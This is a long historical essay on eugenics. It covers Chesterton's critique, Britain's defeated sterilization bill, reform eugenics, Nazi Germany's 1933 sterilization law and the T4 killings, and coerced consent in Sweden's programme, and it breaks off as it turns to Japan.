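Some critics raised objections that better data could not have answered. The most famous was the writer G. K. Chesterton, who drafted much of *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922) before the First World War. He described eugenics as control by some people over the marriages of others, and probably by the few over the many. He said he was publishing his notes because England's rulers still took Prussia and its "scientific officialism" as their model.

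Chesterton gave the nickname "Autocrats" to defenders of eugenics who promised that a reform would work because they would be there to see that it did. Asked about abuses, they would answer, "I would never go so far as that." Chesterton replied that they were offering to answer for a movement "after it has left their hands". He wrote that a law, like a dog, "will obey its own nature, not yours". It would carry out whatever sense its authors had put into it, but nothing they had forgotten to include. Strode's Virginia act, two years later, did not provide for an advocate independent of the asylum.

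He also attacked the category of feeble-mindedness. The Spectator (1922), reviewing the book, reported his argument that insanity was a definite state, "an isolated thing like leprosy", whereas no clear line separated the weak-minded from everyone else. A law against the weak-minded would apply to anyone a doctor happened to call weak-minded. Willie Mallory had been committed in much the same way in Virginia in 1916.

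On these two points Chesterton predicted events better than most of the scientists did, but readers in 1922 had some reason to discount him. He held that eugenics was equally wrong "applied to a thousand people or applied to three", so his book offered little help in telling a dangerous scheme from a fairly harmless one. He disliked the scientific organization of society in general, and a critic who condemns every such scheme is bound to be right about the bad ones. Cain, in *G.K. Chesterton's essay "What Is Eugenics?" (1922)*, adds that Chesterton faced accusations of antisemitism and that his language will offend modern readers.

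The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which had provoked Chesterton, allowed the authorities to keep people judged feeble-minded in institutions indefinitely. Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP, fought the bill through late-night sittings with scores of amendments. He objected that it put people's liberty in the hands of specialists, and he accused the eugenicists behind it of wanting to breed the working class like cattle. Parliament passed the bill by a large majority, but it did not permit sterilization, which some eugenic lobbyists had wanted.

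The Catholic Church opposed eugenics from early on, according to Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics*. In December 1930, Pope Pius XI declared in the encyclical *Casti connubii* that the state had no direct power over the bodies of people who had committed no crime. His objection would have applied equally if all of Goddard's family trees had been accurate. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in *Buck v. Bell*, was a Catholic, but he gave no reasons for his vote.

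### Why Britain never passed a sterilization law

Britain had Galton's movement and some of the world's best geneticists, but Parliament never legalized eugenic sterilization. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes the Eugenics Society's campaign and Fisher's figure of 17 per cent.

In 1929 an official committee reported that the number of certified "mental defectives" had almost doubled in twenty years, and urged serious consideration of sterilization. Encouraged by the report and by *Buck v. Bell*, the Eugenics Society drafted a bill and distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president, Bernard Mallet, knew that many doctors were opposed. He asked Fisher for another pamphlet, which Fisher did not write. Mallet wanted "something technical and rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they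 assumed.

The doctors had evidence of their own. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported that very few parents of the 2,500 inmates at one asylum were certifiable. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, estimated that only about one certified defective in twenty had a certified parent, so even a compulsory law could cut the numbers by no more than 5 per cent in a generation, and a voluntary one would do less. He called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". Tredgold's count would have missed parents of low intelligence who had not been certified. But a law limited to certified people would have missed them too, so his figure was a better guide than Fisher's for judging this bill.

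In July 1930 Mallet had called the 17 per cent estimate one of the Society's chief weapons. By October, Fisher observed that most members of the Society's sterilization committee would be afraid to mention it. The next edition of the campaign pamphlet left it out. Carlos Blacker, the Society's general secretary, complained to the biologist Julian Huxley that Fisher had meant the estimate only as an academic calculation, and that he could not find out what figure Fisher would defend in practice.

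Major A. G. Church introduced the sterilisation bill in the House of Commons on 21 July 1931. It applied only to people certified as mentally deficient, and it required the consent of the patient and the family as well as official medical approval. MPs rejected it by 167 votes to 89, with 130 of the votes against coming from Labour. One stated objection was that these patients might be unable to give meaningful consent.

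Labour's opposition, the doctors' doubts and the Church's recent condemnation all worked against the bill, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The quality of British genetics explains little of the bill's failure, since Fisher and Huxley both supported sterilization and American states had passed harsher laws based on the same research. Britain's refusal spared people an operation, but the 1913 Act still let officials prevent births by keeping them in institutions during their fertile years.

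After the defeat, Blacker wrote to a supporter, Mr H, that the bill had always been the "thin end of a wedge", with a wider law to follow for people with hereditary diseases and physical defects. This seems to concede the slippery-slope argument, though Aylward and McGuire see some creative framing in it. Mr H was a father of six with deformed hands and feet, whose sterilization members of the Society had paid for in February 1931. Blacker wanted to use his story in the next campaign because nobody could doubt that Mr H understood what he was asking for.

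The Society now argued that rich and poor should have equal access to sterilization. A rich man could pay a private surgeon for the operation, but public hospitals feared legal trouble if they sterilized a poor man. The Society's files contain forty-seven enquiries about sterilization from between 1930 and 1936. Nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on their condition. Others wanted reliable birth control. These letters show that some people wanted the operation for themselves, which is easy to forget given the history of Virginia's asylums.

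A government committee under Laurence Brock, which dismissed Goddard's work, reported in 1934. According to Bodmer and colleagues, it clearly opposed compulsion and unanimously supported voluntary sterilization with safeguards. At least two doctors would have to consider each case. If a patient could not give reasonable consent, a parent or guardian would have to consent instead. These safeguards answered the MPs' objection on paper, but like the Virginia act, they let other people decide for the least capable patients. Parliament never acted on the report.

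### Reform eugenics

By the 1930s many supporters of eugenics had accepted much of the criticism. They dropped the cruder claims about race and class but still aimed to improve human heredity. Historians call their movement reform eugenics.

In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, led by the Boston neurologist Abraham Myerson, published one of the most thorough corrections of eugenicists' claims. Time's *Sterilization Flayed* reported its conclusion that most sterilization laws owed more to "a desire to elevate the human race" than to proven facts. *Eugenical Sterilization* (Stix, 1937) reviewed the committee's findings in detail. Campaigners claimed that mental disease was increasing and that the mentally ill had more children than other people. The committee found that the rate of each disease at a given age had hardly changed in twenty years. Totals had risen in some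 states because people were living longer and more hospital places were available. Mentally ill people seemed to marry less and have fewer children than others. Even Paul Popenoe, an ardent advocate of sterilization, admitted this of those in California's institutions.

The committee concluded that there was "no new social or biological emergency". It recommended that sterilization be voluntary and available to patients both inside and outside state institutions. It also ranked the conditions for which doctors might consider the operation. Huntington's chorea, a fatal brain disease whose inheritance was well understood, came first, followed by feeble-mindedness that ran in families, schizophrenia, manic depression and epilepsy. The committee had found only that the last three might have some hereditary factor. Although it corrected the evidence and rejected compulsion, it still treated sterilization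 as a reasonable response to conditions whose causes it said nobody knew.

Left-wing geneticists made a different correction. J. B. S. Haldane had argued in 1924 that nobody yet knew how far heredity explained mental differences between social classes. He thought it "a curious policy" to fight the evils of inequality by preserving inequality. In 1939 he and twenty-two other geneticists signed the Geneticists' Manifesto, arguing that selection could work fairly only in a society with much greater economic equality. But they hoped for more than Fisher did. As Bodmer and colleagues point out, they thought it genetically possible to raise the average person nearly to the level of the most gifted people then living, within a "comparatively small number of generations".

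Haldane (1938) also warned in *Heredity and Politics* that using scanty knowledge prematurely would achieve little and would "discredit the branch of science" in which he worked. Galton had given much the same reason for caution three decades earlier.

Frederick Osborn, a businessman who became the most influential figure in the American Eugenics Society, was the leading reformer in the United States. He rejected the idea that whole races or classes were inferior, and wanted to improve living conditions so that parents' free choices would raise the quality of the population. His society also sought allies in medicine. The *Summary of the round table conference* (1937) records that the society proposed a meeting with physicians, held at the New York Academy of Medicine that April. In 1968 Osborn wrote that eugenic goals would most likely be reached under another name.

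Eugenics could also survive new findings in genetics. In *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, a 1948 article, Slater accepted that most mental traits depend on many genes (now called polygenic traits). He argued that this kind of inheritance mattered far more for practical eugenics than single-gene inheritance did.

Lionel Penrose, a British doctor and geneticist, went further than the reformers and gave up the aim itself. His survey of 1,280 patients at Colchester, published in 1938, showed that mental deficiency had many causes, both genetic and environmental. He used statistical methods Fisher had invented to argue that a slight improvement in living conditions could outweigh any genetic effect of differences in birth rates. He also doubted that any group of experts could decide which traits were desirable. In 1945 he succeeded Fisher as Galton Professor of Eugenics in London,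 and by 1963 he had removed the word "eugenics" from the names of his department and its journal. Aylward and colleagues quote a private 1951 complaint from inside the Eugenics Society that Penrose's statements were "just about our most serious problem".

As the genetic case for sterilization weakened, its supporters relied more on the cost of care. Virginia's hospital board had already used this argument in 1923, and *The Sterilization of Mental Defectives* (1926) described mental defectives as "an ever growing financial burden" and called prevention sensible even "as a plain business proposition". According to Paul, the argument became much more persuasive in the Depression. Most American eugenicists had earlier preferred to keep the feeble-minded in institutions, but sterilizing and releasing them was cheaper, and some prominent opponents of sterilization changed their minds.

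Expectations for sterilization also fell. The Spectator (1932) discussed a committee that recommended it in certain cases but did not expect it to reduce mental deficiency materially in the near future. Sterilization could still be defended as a way to save money on each patient released, even if it did not change the next generation and the patient's condition was not hereditary. Punnett, with his figure of 8,000 years, and Penrose, with his survey, were answering a claim about heredity, so their work gave a hospital board that needed to cut its budget no reason to stop sterilizing patients.

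## Germany from 1933 to 1945: from eugenic science to sterilization and murder

The cost of care was a powerful argument in Germany too, where eugenics was called racial hygiene. Before 1914 the German movement differed little from the British and American ones, according to *Eugenics*, an article in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia. It grew more radical after the First World War, when some supporters complained that the nation's best men had died at the front while "unproductive" people lived on in asylums and prisons. In 1920 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the jurist Karl Binding published a book on the destruction of lives "not worth living".

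In 1932 health officials in Prussia, the largest German state, drafted a law for voluntary sterilization. Hitler came to power in January 1933, and on 14 July his government turned the draft into a law for compulsory sterilization. The museum's *The Biological State* lists the law's authors as Arthur Gütt, a doctor who directed public health; Falk Ruttke, a lawyer; and Ernst Rüdin, a psychiatrist and early leader of the racial hygiene movement.

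### The law of July 1933

The Reich Government's *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933) allowed sterilization for eight conditions: congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic-depressive illness, hereditary epilepsy, Huntington's chorea, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious hereditary deformity. A person with one of these could be sterilized if medical experience made it highly probable that their children would suffer serious hereditary defects. The law also allowed sterilization for severe alcoholism.

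Patients could apply to be sterilized, with a doctor's certificate that they understood the operation. Public health doctors could also apply to have someone sterilized, and heads of institutions could apply for their inmates. A new hereditary health court then decided the case. Its members were a judge, a public health doctor and a second doctor with expert knowledge of eugenics. They met in private, decided by majority vote and had to give written reasons. Doctors called as witnesses had to disclose what patients had told them in confidence.

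The patient had one month to appeal to a higher court with the same mix of members, and no surgeon could operate until that court had ruled. Its decision was final. If the patient still refused, the police could use "direct force".

Some of these safeguards were better than those in Virginia, where a superintendent's own board judged his petitions. In Germany, a public health doctor who had applied for a sterilization could not sit on the court that decided the case, and neither the applicant nor a member of the court could perform the operation. But unlike Laughlin's model law, the German rules for hearings did not give the patient a lawyer at public expense. Two of the court's three members were doctors, one of them chosen for knowledge of eugenics.

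The law also treated it as settled that schizophrenia was hereditary, though Rüdin had reason to doubt that its inheritance was simple. He had tested whether a single recessive gene caused the illness, in which case a quarter of the children of two healthy carriers would be affected. *'Almost nothing is firmly established'* recounts that he found the illness in only 5 per cent and did not change his views. That is higher than the rate in the general population, so some of the risk may well have been inherited, but his figures were of little use to a court in predicting whether a person's children would be ill. Rüdin also studied manic-depressive illness from 1922 to 1925 but never published the work. The subtitle of *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"* describes its findings as "subordinated to eugenic ideology".

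### What the courts did

The law took effect on 1 January 1934. *Sterilization Law in Germany* (1936), an article in the American Catholic journal *The Ecclesiastical Review*, reported the Justice Ministry's figures for the first year.

| | Number in 1934 |
|---|---|
| Petitions | 84,525 |
| Sterilizations ordered | 56,244 |
| Sterilizations refused | 3,692 |
| Appeals against an order | 8,219 |
| Appeals dealt with by the end of the year | 5,245 |
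| Appeals granted | 377 |

The German courts ordered sterilization in 94 per cent of the cases they decided, and about 7 per cent of the appeals they dealt with succeeded. American states had sterilized about 16,000 people in nearly thirty years.

A high rate of approval does not prove that the courts were careless, because officials may have brought only clear cases. *German Eugenics in Practice* (1936), a report by the British psychiatrist Eliot Slater, is a better guide to how careful they were. Slater, who did not oppose eugenics, had talked to German doctors and read some of their case files. He thought the clinics' reports on patients were long and well reasoned, and he believed that any reputable clinic would consider a case without bias.

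Many of the details he gave suggest the opposite. The official intelligence test included the questions "Who was Bismarck?" and "What is truth?" Doctors put little trust in it and relied mainly on whether a person had persistently failed to hold any position in life, backed by a poor school record. By this standard, they could easily diagnose poverty as a hereditary disease. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Sterilization*, courts sterilized many people as "feeble-minded" after police officers or social workers had labelled them "asocial".

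In *Appeals Against Sterilization*, Slater reviewed a set of appeals and found that the courts disagreed with one another. One court spared three "imbecile" youths because they could work on the land. Another upheld the sterilization of a habitual criminal with no proven mental defect, reasoning that his crimes justified assuming one. A third spared a musician with manic-depressive illness because his talent was also hereditary. Slater also knew of a hospital that had arranged for an officer in the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, to escape sterilization after a mild attack of schizophrenia. He denied, however, that the authorities used the law to punish political opponents.

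One of Slater's cases shows why errors were hard to correct. A doctor's daughter developed epileptic fits, and her father learned that she would have to be reported for sterilization. He took her from one specialist to another until a surgeon found a large cyst in her brain and removed it. The fits stopped. Her epilepsy had not been hereditary, and she escaped sterilization because her father was a doctor who kept looking for another opinion. Slater wrote that "such cases cannot be published", because they might bring the law into disrepute. Other doctors and patients' families therefore could not learn from the mistake.

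Slater found that patients rarely protested, because they knew it would have no effect. The proportion who appealed ranged from 1 per cent in some districts to two-thirds in others. When Catholics in Bavaria printed a pamphlet urging every patient to appeal, the authorities seized and destroyed it.

Doctors sterilized an estimated 400,000 people under the law. Moses and Stone (2012), in *Eugenics and genocide*, put the number at 300,000 by the outbreak of war and another 100,000 by May 1945, together about one per cent of Germans aged between 14 and 50. Hundreds of people died as a result, most of them women, because the operation on women required opening the abdomen.

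The government had not hidden the scale of the plan. In December 1933, before the courts opened, *Sterilisation Law* (1933) in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle reported that German medical experts expected about 400,000 sterilizations "in the near future", half of them for feeble-mindedness.

### How foreign experts judged the law

American eugenicists were impressed. Popenoe wrote in *The German Sterilization Law* (*Journal of Heredity*, 1934) that the law was "no hasty improvisation of the Nazi regime". He said that German eugenicists had discussed it for years and that it was "merely an accident" that Hitler's government was the one ready to enact it. He added that Hitler had studied the leading German textbook on heredity while in prison, "evidently" to good purpose.

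Popenoe was right that the idea was older than the Nazi regime. But the Prussian officials had drafted a voluntary law. The change of government, which he called an accident, made it compulsory and so removed the main protection for patients.

*Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (1933), in the journal *Eugenical News*, praised safeguards such as the special courts and the automatic delay during an appeal, and concluded that "from a legal point of view nothing more could be desired". Some people feared that the law might become an "instrument of tyranny" against non-Nordic races, but the article found it difficult to see how. It argued that American states had carried out more than 16,000 legal sterilizations, and that nobody had ever suggested a eugenic mistake or a case of racial, religious or political prejudice. This lack of complaints was weak evidence, however, because many of Virginia's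 patients later said that nobody had told them what their operation was for. Laughlin was also one of the journal's editors, and the article remarked that the German law read almost like his own model.

Kühl's *The Nazi Connection* (1994) describes how William Peter, secretary of the American Public Health Association, spent six months travelling through Germany on a German-American foundation's stipend. Peter met the officials in charge of the sterilization law and came home convinced they were applying it in a "legally and scientifically fair way". He told American colleagues that the two levels of courts would prevent abuse. Leon Whitney of the American Eugenics Society called the law one of the "great forward steps of our civilization", according to the Argus Leader's *American Lauds Sterilization Law* (1933). Joseph DeJarnette, the Virginia superintendent, complained that "the Germans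 are beating us at our own game".

Some American newspaper editors were more suspicious. They noticed how many people the law would affect and feared that "Hitlerites" would use it against Jews and political opponents.

*Eugenical News* was mostly right about the text of the 1933 law, which did not order the sterilization of Jews or any other ethnic group. But the regime often sterilized people on racial grounds without using the law. By the end of 1937, doctors working with a secret Gestapo programme had sterilized at least 385 multiracial children and teenagers from the Rhineland, after officials pressed their families to consent. The regime also sterilized about 2,500 Roma, only about 500 of them under the law. The experts had asked whether officials could misuse the statute. It was better to ask, as the editors had, what this government was likely to do, and that question required no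 knowledge of genetics.

The Catholic article of 1936, published three years before the killing began, came even closer to what followed. It argued that if the state had a right over the bodies of innocent people, there was "no essential difference" between that and a right over their lives. This was a moral argument, not a forecast, and its author would have made it even against a mild law.

### Did American laws shape the German one?

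American eugenicists also thought they deserved some of the credit for the law. Jewish Currents' *American Eugenics and German Nazism* quotes a 1934 letter from C. M. Goethe, a leader of the movement in California, to a colleague. Goethe had just returned from Germany and reported that the colleague's work had "jolted into action a great government of 60 million people".

Kühl argues that American influence was strong. He points out that the German law followed the basic guidelines of Laughlin's model, including a special court, though it was slightly more moderate. Popenoe and the Californian campaigner Eugene Gosney had published a study of 6,000 sterilizations in 1929, and a German edition appeared the next year. Leaders of the German programme repeatedly told a representative of an American maternal health committee, who visited in 1935, that they had studied California's experience carefully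 before writing their law. Otto Wagener, who had run the Nazi party's economic policy office, recalled Hitler saying that he had read the American laws "with great interest". According to Wagener, Hitler accepted that mistakes would sometimes happen but said that this did not make such laws wrong.

Other historians think this overstates the American influence. The Germans who advised on the law knew what California and Virginia had done, but there is little evidence that they relied on it. Eugenicists in many countries had shared ideas for decades, so it makes little sense to trace the German law to any one country. Denmark had passed a sterilization law in 1929, and Rüdin's institute in Munich had long done its own research. The Prussian draft was also German, although *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on one of Rüdin's students, says that Laughlin's 1922 book helped inspire it.

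Much of the testimony for American influence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate it. Californian campaigners wanted their work to have had influence abroad. German officials wanted foreign respectability, and Kühl himself shows that Nazi newspapers eagerly reprinted American praise. The Germans used American evidence and arguments, but nobody has shown that they would have acted differently without them.

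The contacts between the two movements weakened the value of the Americans' approval. The American experts were judging a version of their own proposals, so their opinion was hardly independent, though an outsider in 1934 might have been reassured that experts in another country, under a different government, found the German law sound.

### From sterilization to killing

Hitler considered killing disabled patients as early as 1935 but planned to wait for a war, according to *Mass Murder for the Sake of the Volksgemeinschaft* (Bottger, 2000), a review of Henry Friedlander's *The Origins of Nazi Genocide*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Final Solutions* describes the war as "pretext and cover" for killing people whom the regime regarded as a burden on the nation's resources.

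The killing began with children. In 1939 the Interior Ministry told midwives and doctors to register babies born with severe defects. Three medical experts judged each case, usually without seeing the child. Staff in about thirty hospital wards killed the children the experts selected, by overdose or starvation, and officials gave the parents a false cause of death. Friedlander counted about 5,000 victims up to 1945, while the museum estimates 10,000.

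In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorization for the "mercy death" of patients judged incurable, and dated it 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. The programme for adults was called T4 after its headquarters at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff at six institutions (Grafeneck, Brandenburg, Hartheim, Sonnenstein, Bernburg and Hadamar) killed more than 70,000 people with carbon monoxide in gas chambers disguised as showers. Psychiatrists sat on the planning committees, reported their own patients and coordinated the transports to these institutions, according to *Psychiatry during the Nazi era*.

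Hitler stopped the gassings on 24 August 1941, after news of them had spread and caused unrest, but doctors and nurses kept killing patients in ordinary hospitals by starvation and drugs. The last known child victim, a four-year-old named Richard Jenne, died in a Bavarian hospital on 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered. The museum estimates that the programmes, in all their forms, killed 250,000 people. Thys (2026) gives a figure of 300,000 in *Was the killing and forced sterilization of psychiatric patients in nazi Germany a genocide?*

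None of the safeguards in the 1933 sterilization law applied to these killings. No court heard the cases, and families could not appeal decisions that officials kept secret from them.

Some of the people and arguments behind the sterilization programme carried over to the killing. Herbert Linden, a health official in the Interior Ministry, had defended the sterilization law by citing a pamphlet from California, and he later became one of the chief organizers of the killing. Propaganda for sterilization had also taught the public to think of patients as an expense. The Nazi party's racial policy office told viewers of its film *Erbkrank* ("Hereditarily Ill") that four "feebleminded siblings" had cost the state 153,000 marks. Laughlin bought an English version, and it was shown 28 times to American audiences in 1937 and 1938.

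But killing patients added little to the eugenic aim, because people who had already been sterilized or would spend their lives in a locked ward were not going to have children. Patients judged unproductive were in particular danger, which suggests that the cost of keeping them mattered more than their heredity. The museum notes that many experts who had once rejected killing as a eugenic measure came to support it "for the good of the Fatherland". These experts had accepted sterilization but not murder until the government and the war gave them a different reason for it.

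### Eugenics and the Holocaust

In 1941 German units began shooting Jews in the Soviet Union, and they killed more than a million. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted a method that put less strain on the killers and turned to the example of T4. More than ninety men from T4 ran the gas chambers at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, the three camps built to murder the Jews of occupied Poland.

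Historians disagree about how much this connection explains. Friedlander, who had survived Auschwitz, called the murder of patients "the first chapter of Nazi genocide". He argued that the regime set out to destroy disabled people, Jews and Roma because of a single racist and biomedical vision. T4 had shown the government that its officials would cooperate in mass murder and that ordinary men and women would carry it out. Friedlander stressed the decision in the spring of 1940 to kill Jewish patients as a group, whatever their condition, a year before the wider murder of Jews began.

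In a review of Friedlander's book, Steinweis (1996) defends him against the charge of leaving antisemitism out of his account of the Holocaust, since Friedlander treated antisemitism as integral to German eugenics by 1933. Steinweis contrasts him with Daniel Goldhagen, who kept the killing of patients separate from the killing of Jews and pointed out that Germans had protested only against the former.

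Moses and Stone call the link between eugenics and genocide "highly contingent". Many countries had eugenic programmes without committing genocide. Even in Germany, only those racial hygienists who also believed in an "Aryan" master race singled out Jews, while others found no scientific basis for antisemitism. Eugenicists mostly wanted to "improve" their own population, and T4 was meant to remove unwanted traits from people the Nazis counted as Aryan, whereas the regime murdered Jews because it feared that "international" Jewry had the power to destroy Germany. Moses and Stone accept that T4 staff and technology went on to the death camps, but do not think this explains why the regime wanted to kill the Jews.

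They do see similarities between eugenics and genocide. In both, a state claims the right to decide who should make up its population. Both drew on the same fantasies of racial purity, and both became more dangerous when leaders believed the nation's survival was at stake.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Friedlander's best evidence is about how the regime learned to kill, while Moses and Stone's is about whom it chose to kill. T4 supplied a tested method and experienced staff, but not the belief that Jews were a threat to Germany, without which the regime would not have used the method against millions of them. Friedlander's claim about a single vision is also weaker for the Roma, since Bottger cites Guenter Lewy's finding that the Nazis never intended to kill them all.

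### Schizophrenia in Germany after the war

In *Psychiatric genocide* (2010), Torrey and Yolken examined whether schizophrenia became rarer in Germany after the war, as it should have if it was inherited as simply as the law's supporters believed. They estimated that the regime had sterilized or killed between 220,000 and 269,500 people with schizophrenia, or 73 to 100 per cent of all those living in Germany from 1939 to 1945.

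After the war, few people in Germany had schizophrenia at any one time, as expected after the state had killed so many patients. But the rate of new cases was unexpectedly high. Torrey and Yolken concluded that the programme rested on mistaken genetics and had "no apparent long-term effect" on how often schizophrenia occurred.

This is good evidence that the policy brought no visible benefit, but it does not show that schizophrenia has no genetic basis. Suppose a person's risk is the sum of many small influences, most of them genetic, and the 1 per cent of people with the highest risk become ill. If none of them has children, the average risk among parents falls by only 0.027 of a standard deviation, because nearly everyone else still has children. If 80 per cent of the variation in risk is inherited, the average risk among the children falls by 0.022 of a standard deviation, and the proportion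 who become ill drops from 100 in 10,000 to about 94.

The single-gene theory would have predicted a fall to 83. Researchers would need to compare two groups of about 480,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the smaller fall. Even then, wartime hunger, migration to cities and changes in diagnosis could have hidden it.

The real effect was probably even smaller. Slater reported that by 1936 German critics of the law were citing a finding that practically all the children of people with schizophrenia were born before the parent fell ill. If that was right, sterilizing the parent after a diagnosis would come too late to prevent those births.

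A committed eugenicist could reply that one generation would not be enough. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* of preventing "defective" people from having children for 600 years, and Popenoe quoted the passage with approval. On that timetable, no result after the war could have counted against the policy. Its supporters wanted hundreds of thousands of people to give up having children for a benefit that nobody then alive could check.

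### How far the German case supports the argument

The 1933 law supports the track-record argument. Its supporters cited its courts and appeals as protection against abuse, but the courts approved nearly every petition they decided. T4 cannot show that such assurances are worthless, because its organizers kept the programme secret and gave the public none. The murder of the Jews has even less bearing on the argument, and anyone who cites it as the result of eugenics has to explain why eugenics did not lead to genocide elsewhere.

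Germany is a stronger example for the slippery-slope argument, but only in part. The Prussian draft never took effect, so experience with voluntary sterilization did not make Germans readier to accept compulsion. The causal evidence is better for the step from sterilization to killing, since Linden worked on both and doctors were already used to reporting their patients to the state. Yet American states and Scandinavian countries sterilized people for decades without going on to murder them, and in Germany the killing also took a dictatorship and a war.

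A planner in a democracy can fairly answer that neither of these is present, but Prussian health officials could have said the same in 1932. They were drafting a law on voluntary sterilization for a republic, and within a year a dictatorship had taken over their draft and removed the requirement of consent.

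## Milder programmes: Sweden, Japan, Singapore and Dor Yeshorim

A dictatorship passed Germany's sterilization law, which let the police use force on patients who refused. People who defend milder schemes, including parents' choice of embryos, often argue that eugenics did harm because governments imposed it on people who could neither vote against it nor refuse.

Four later programmes test this reply. Sweden and Japan were democracies, and their laws provided for patients' consent. Singapore offered people money and school places. Dor Yeshorim, a Jewish charity in New York, had no state power.

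### Sweden

The Swedish parliament passed sterilization laws in 1934 and 1941 with the support of nearly every party. The first law covered only people whom officials judged unable to understand the operation, and it let doctors sterilize them without consent. The second kept that power but was otherwise voluntary in principle, so that everyone else had to apply in person or agree in writing. It gave three grounds for sterilization:

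- **Eugenic:** the person might pass on mental illness, feeble-mindedness or another serious disease or defect.
- **Social:** the person was plainly unfit to bring up children, because of mental disorder or an "asocial" way of life.
- **Medical:** pregnancy would seriously endanger a woman's life or health.

The drafters ruled out physical force. The national Medical Board generally had to approve each operation, partly so that doctors would apply the law evenly across the country.

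In 1997 a newspaper investigation into Sweden's sterilizations caused a scandal. Armstrong (1997), in *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent*, reported that the health minister, Margot Wallström, had called the sterilizations barbaric and promised an inquiry. The inquiry, 1997 års steriliseringsutredning, published its final report, *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935*, in 2000. Swedish doctors had reported nearly 63,000 sterilizations between 1935 and 1975, 93 per cent of them on women.

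Two researchers working for the inquiry, Mikael Eivergård and Lars-Eric Jönsson, took a random sample of 1,074 applications. Each read every file separately, then they compared their judgements. They counted an application as voluntary only if they found signs that the person wanted the operation and no signs of pressure.

| | 1935–41 | 1942–55 | 1956–65 | 1966–75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0 | 100 | 186 | 251 |
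| Signs of persuasion or pressure | 0 | 56 | 25 | 21 |
| Sterilization a condition for something else | 0 | 186 | 69 | 8 |
| No valid consent | 21 | 54 | 18 | 2 |
| Impossible to classify | 0 | 28 | 36 | 13 |
| **All applications** | **21** | **424** | **334** | **295** |

If the sample is representative, about 31,000 of the 63,000 operations were voluntary. *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), a summary in the Swedish medical association's journal, Läkartidningen, gives rounded figures for the rest. Doctors operated on about 6,000 people without any consent and on 15,000 in circumstances resembling compulsion. Another 6,000 files showed persuasion or pressure, and the researchers could not classify about 4,000.

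### How Swedish officials obtained consent

The 15,000 cases matter most to the argument, since most of these people had signed a form. They gave what can be called pressured consent, because the officials who wanted them to agree also controlled something they badly needed.

Some asylums and homes offered inmates leave or discharge if they signed an application for sterilisation. The files rarely recorded these bargains, so Eivergård and Jönsson assumed there was one whenever the applicant was an inmate.

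Under a 1938 Swedish law, a woman who obtained an abortion on eugenic grounds usually had to accept sterilization as well, and about 4,000 women did so. The sample left these women out because they had not filed a separate application for sterilization, so it understates the pressure. Doctors also set the condition informally. In 1945 a 28-year-old woman asked for an abortion and said she did not want to be sterilized. Her doctor told her that "she must be sterilized too", and she gave in.

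Local councils could press people to accept sterilization by withholding money or threatening to take a child away. An official wrote in a 1942 file that the applicant was in great need of maternity aid, which the authorities would pay only if she or her husband was sterilized. In 1972 a pregnant woman of 30 refused an abortion, and her doctor called her "unreasonable". Officials then told her that they would take the baby into care at once. According to the doctor's certificate, she now "realized" that abortion and sterilization were the right course.

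Most people at the time regarded such agreements as voluntary, because the applicant could have said no. Officials were also inconsistent about who was able to agree. In one file, tests put a woman's mental age at nine or ten and the examiners distrusted her judgement on other matters, but they decided that she fully understood what sterilization meant and accepted her agreement.

### Why the Swedish safeguards did not stop this

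Under the 1941 bill, a minor's guardian would normally have a chance to comment before the minor was sterilized. The minister described this rule as "a guarantee against abuse", but the Medical Board treated it as a formality. In its 1947 guidelines, the Board corrected the "widespread misunderstanding" that relatives had to agree, and told doctors that a father's or husband's refusal need not stop an application.

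The same guidelines said that sterilization mattered most for the feeble-minded, and that it would significantly reduce their numbers within a couple of generations. Gunnar Dahlberg, who ran Sweden's own institute of racial biology, had already questioned such claims. A year later the Board itself warned doctors that many cases were not hereditary, and that young people sterilized as feeble-minded had quite often reached much higher or even normal intelligence a few years afterwards. But it left the guidelines unchanged until 1975.

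The government also had a clear warning from outside the Board in 1947, when the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, strongly criticized institutions for making sterilization a condition of release. An outsider who read the ombudsman's report could have known then that the consent forms were unreliable. The justice ministry asked other agencies for their opinions, but the inquiry found no sign that parliament or the government did anything more. In 1950 the press took up the sterilization of inmates at an institution called Bodaborg, and institutions sterilized far fewer people afterwards.

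Historians disagree about how unreliable the records of consent were. Maija Runcis concluded that hardly any sterilization in the first two decades was entirely voluntary, and the journalist Maciej Zaremba extended this judgement to practically all 63,000 sterilizations. Officials wrote the files and wanted the Board's approval, so some apparently voluntary cases may have involved pressure. In one file from 1967, a counsellor recorded that a woman was reluctant and would apply only if it helped her to get an abortion, but the doctor wrote in the certificate that she "pleads" for sterilization.

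But Zaremba's claim is hard to believe for the later years. Many files from the 1960s describe women with several children who had tried other contraceptives without success. Since 1976, Swedish law has allowed sterilization only at a person's own request, and people aged 25 or over need no official permission. The number of operations then rose from an average of about 1,500 a year to 8,000. Clearly many Swedes wanted to be sterilized, and the old system had probably been an obstacle for some of them.

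In 1999 Sweden's parliament set compensation at 175,000 kronor for people sterilized against their will. By the end of February 2000 about 1,700 people had applied, and the compensation board had approved 584 of the 662 claims it had decided.

### Japan

Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Act in 1948, a year after its democratic constitution took effect. Its stated aims were to "prevent the birth of inferior descendants from the eugenic viewpoint" and to protect mothers' lives and health. School textbooks still presented the policy as a public benefit in 1975. The Independent's *Japan's top court declares defunct forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* quotes one describing government efforts to improve "the genetic predisposition of the entire public".

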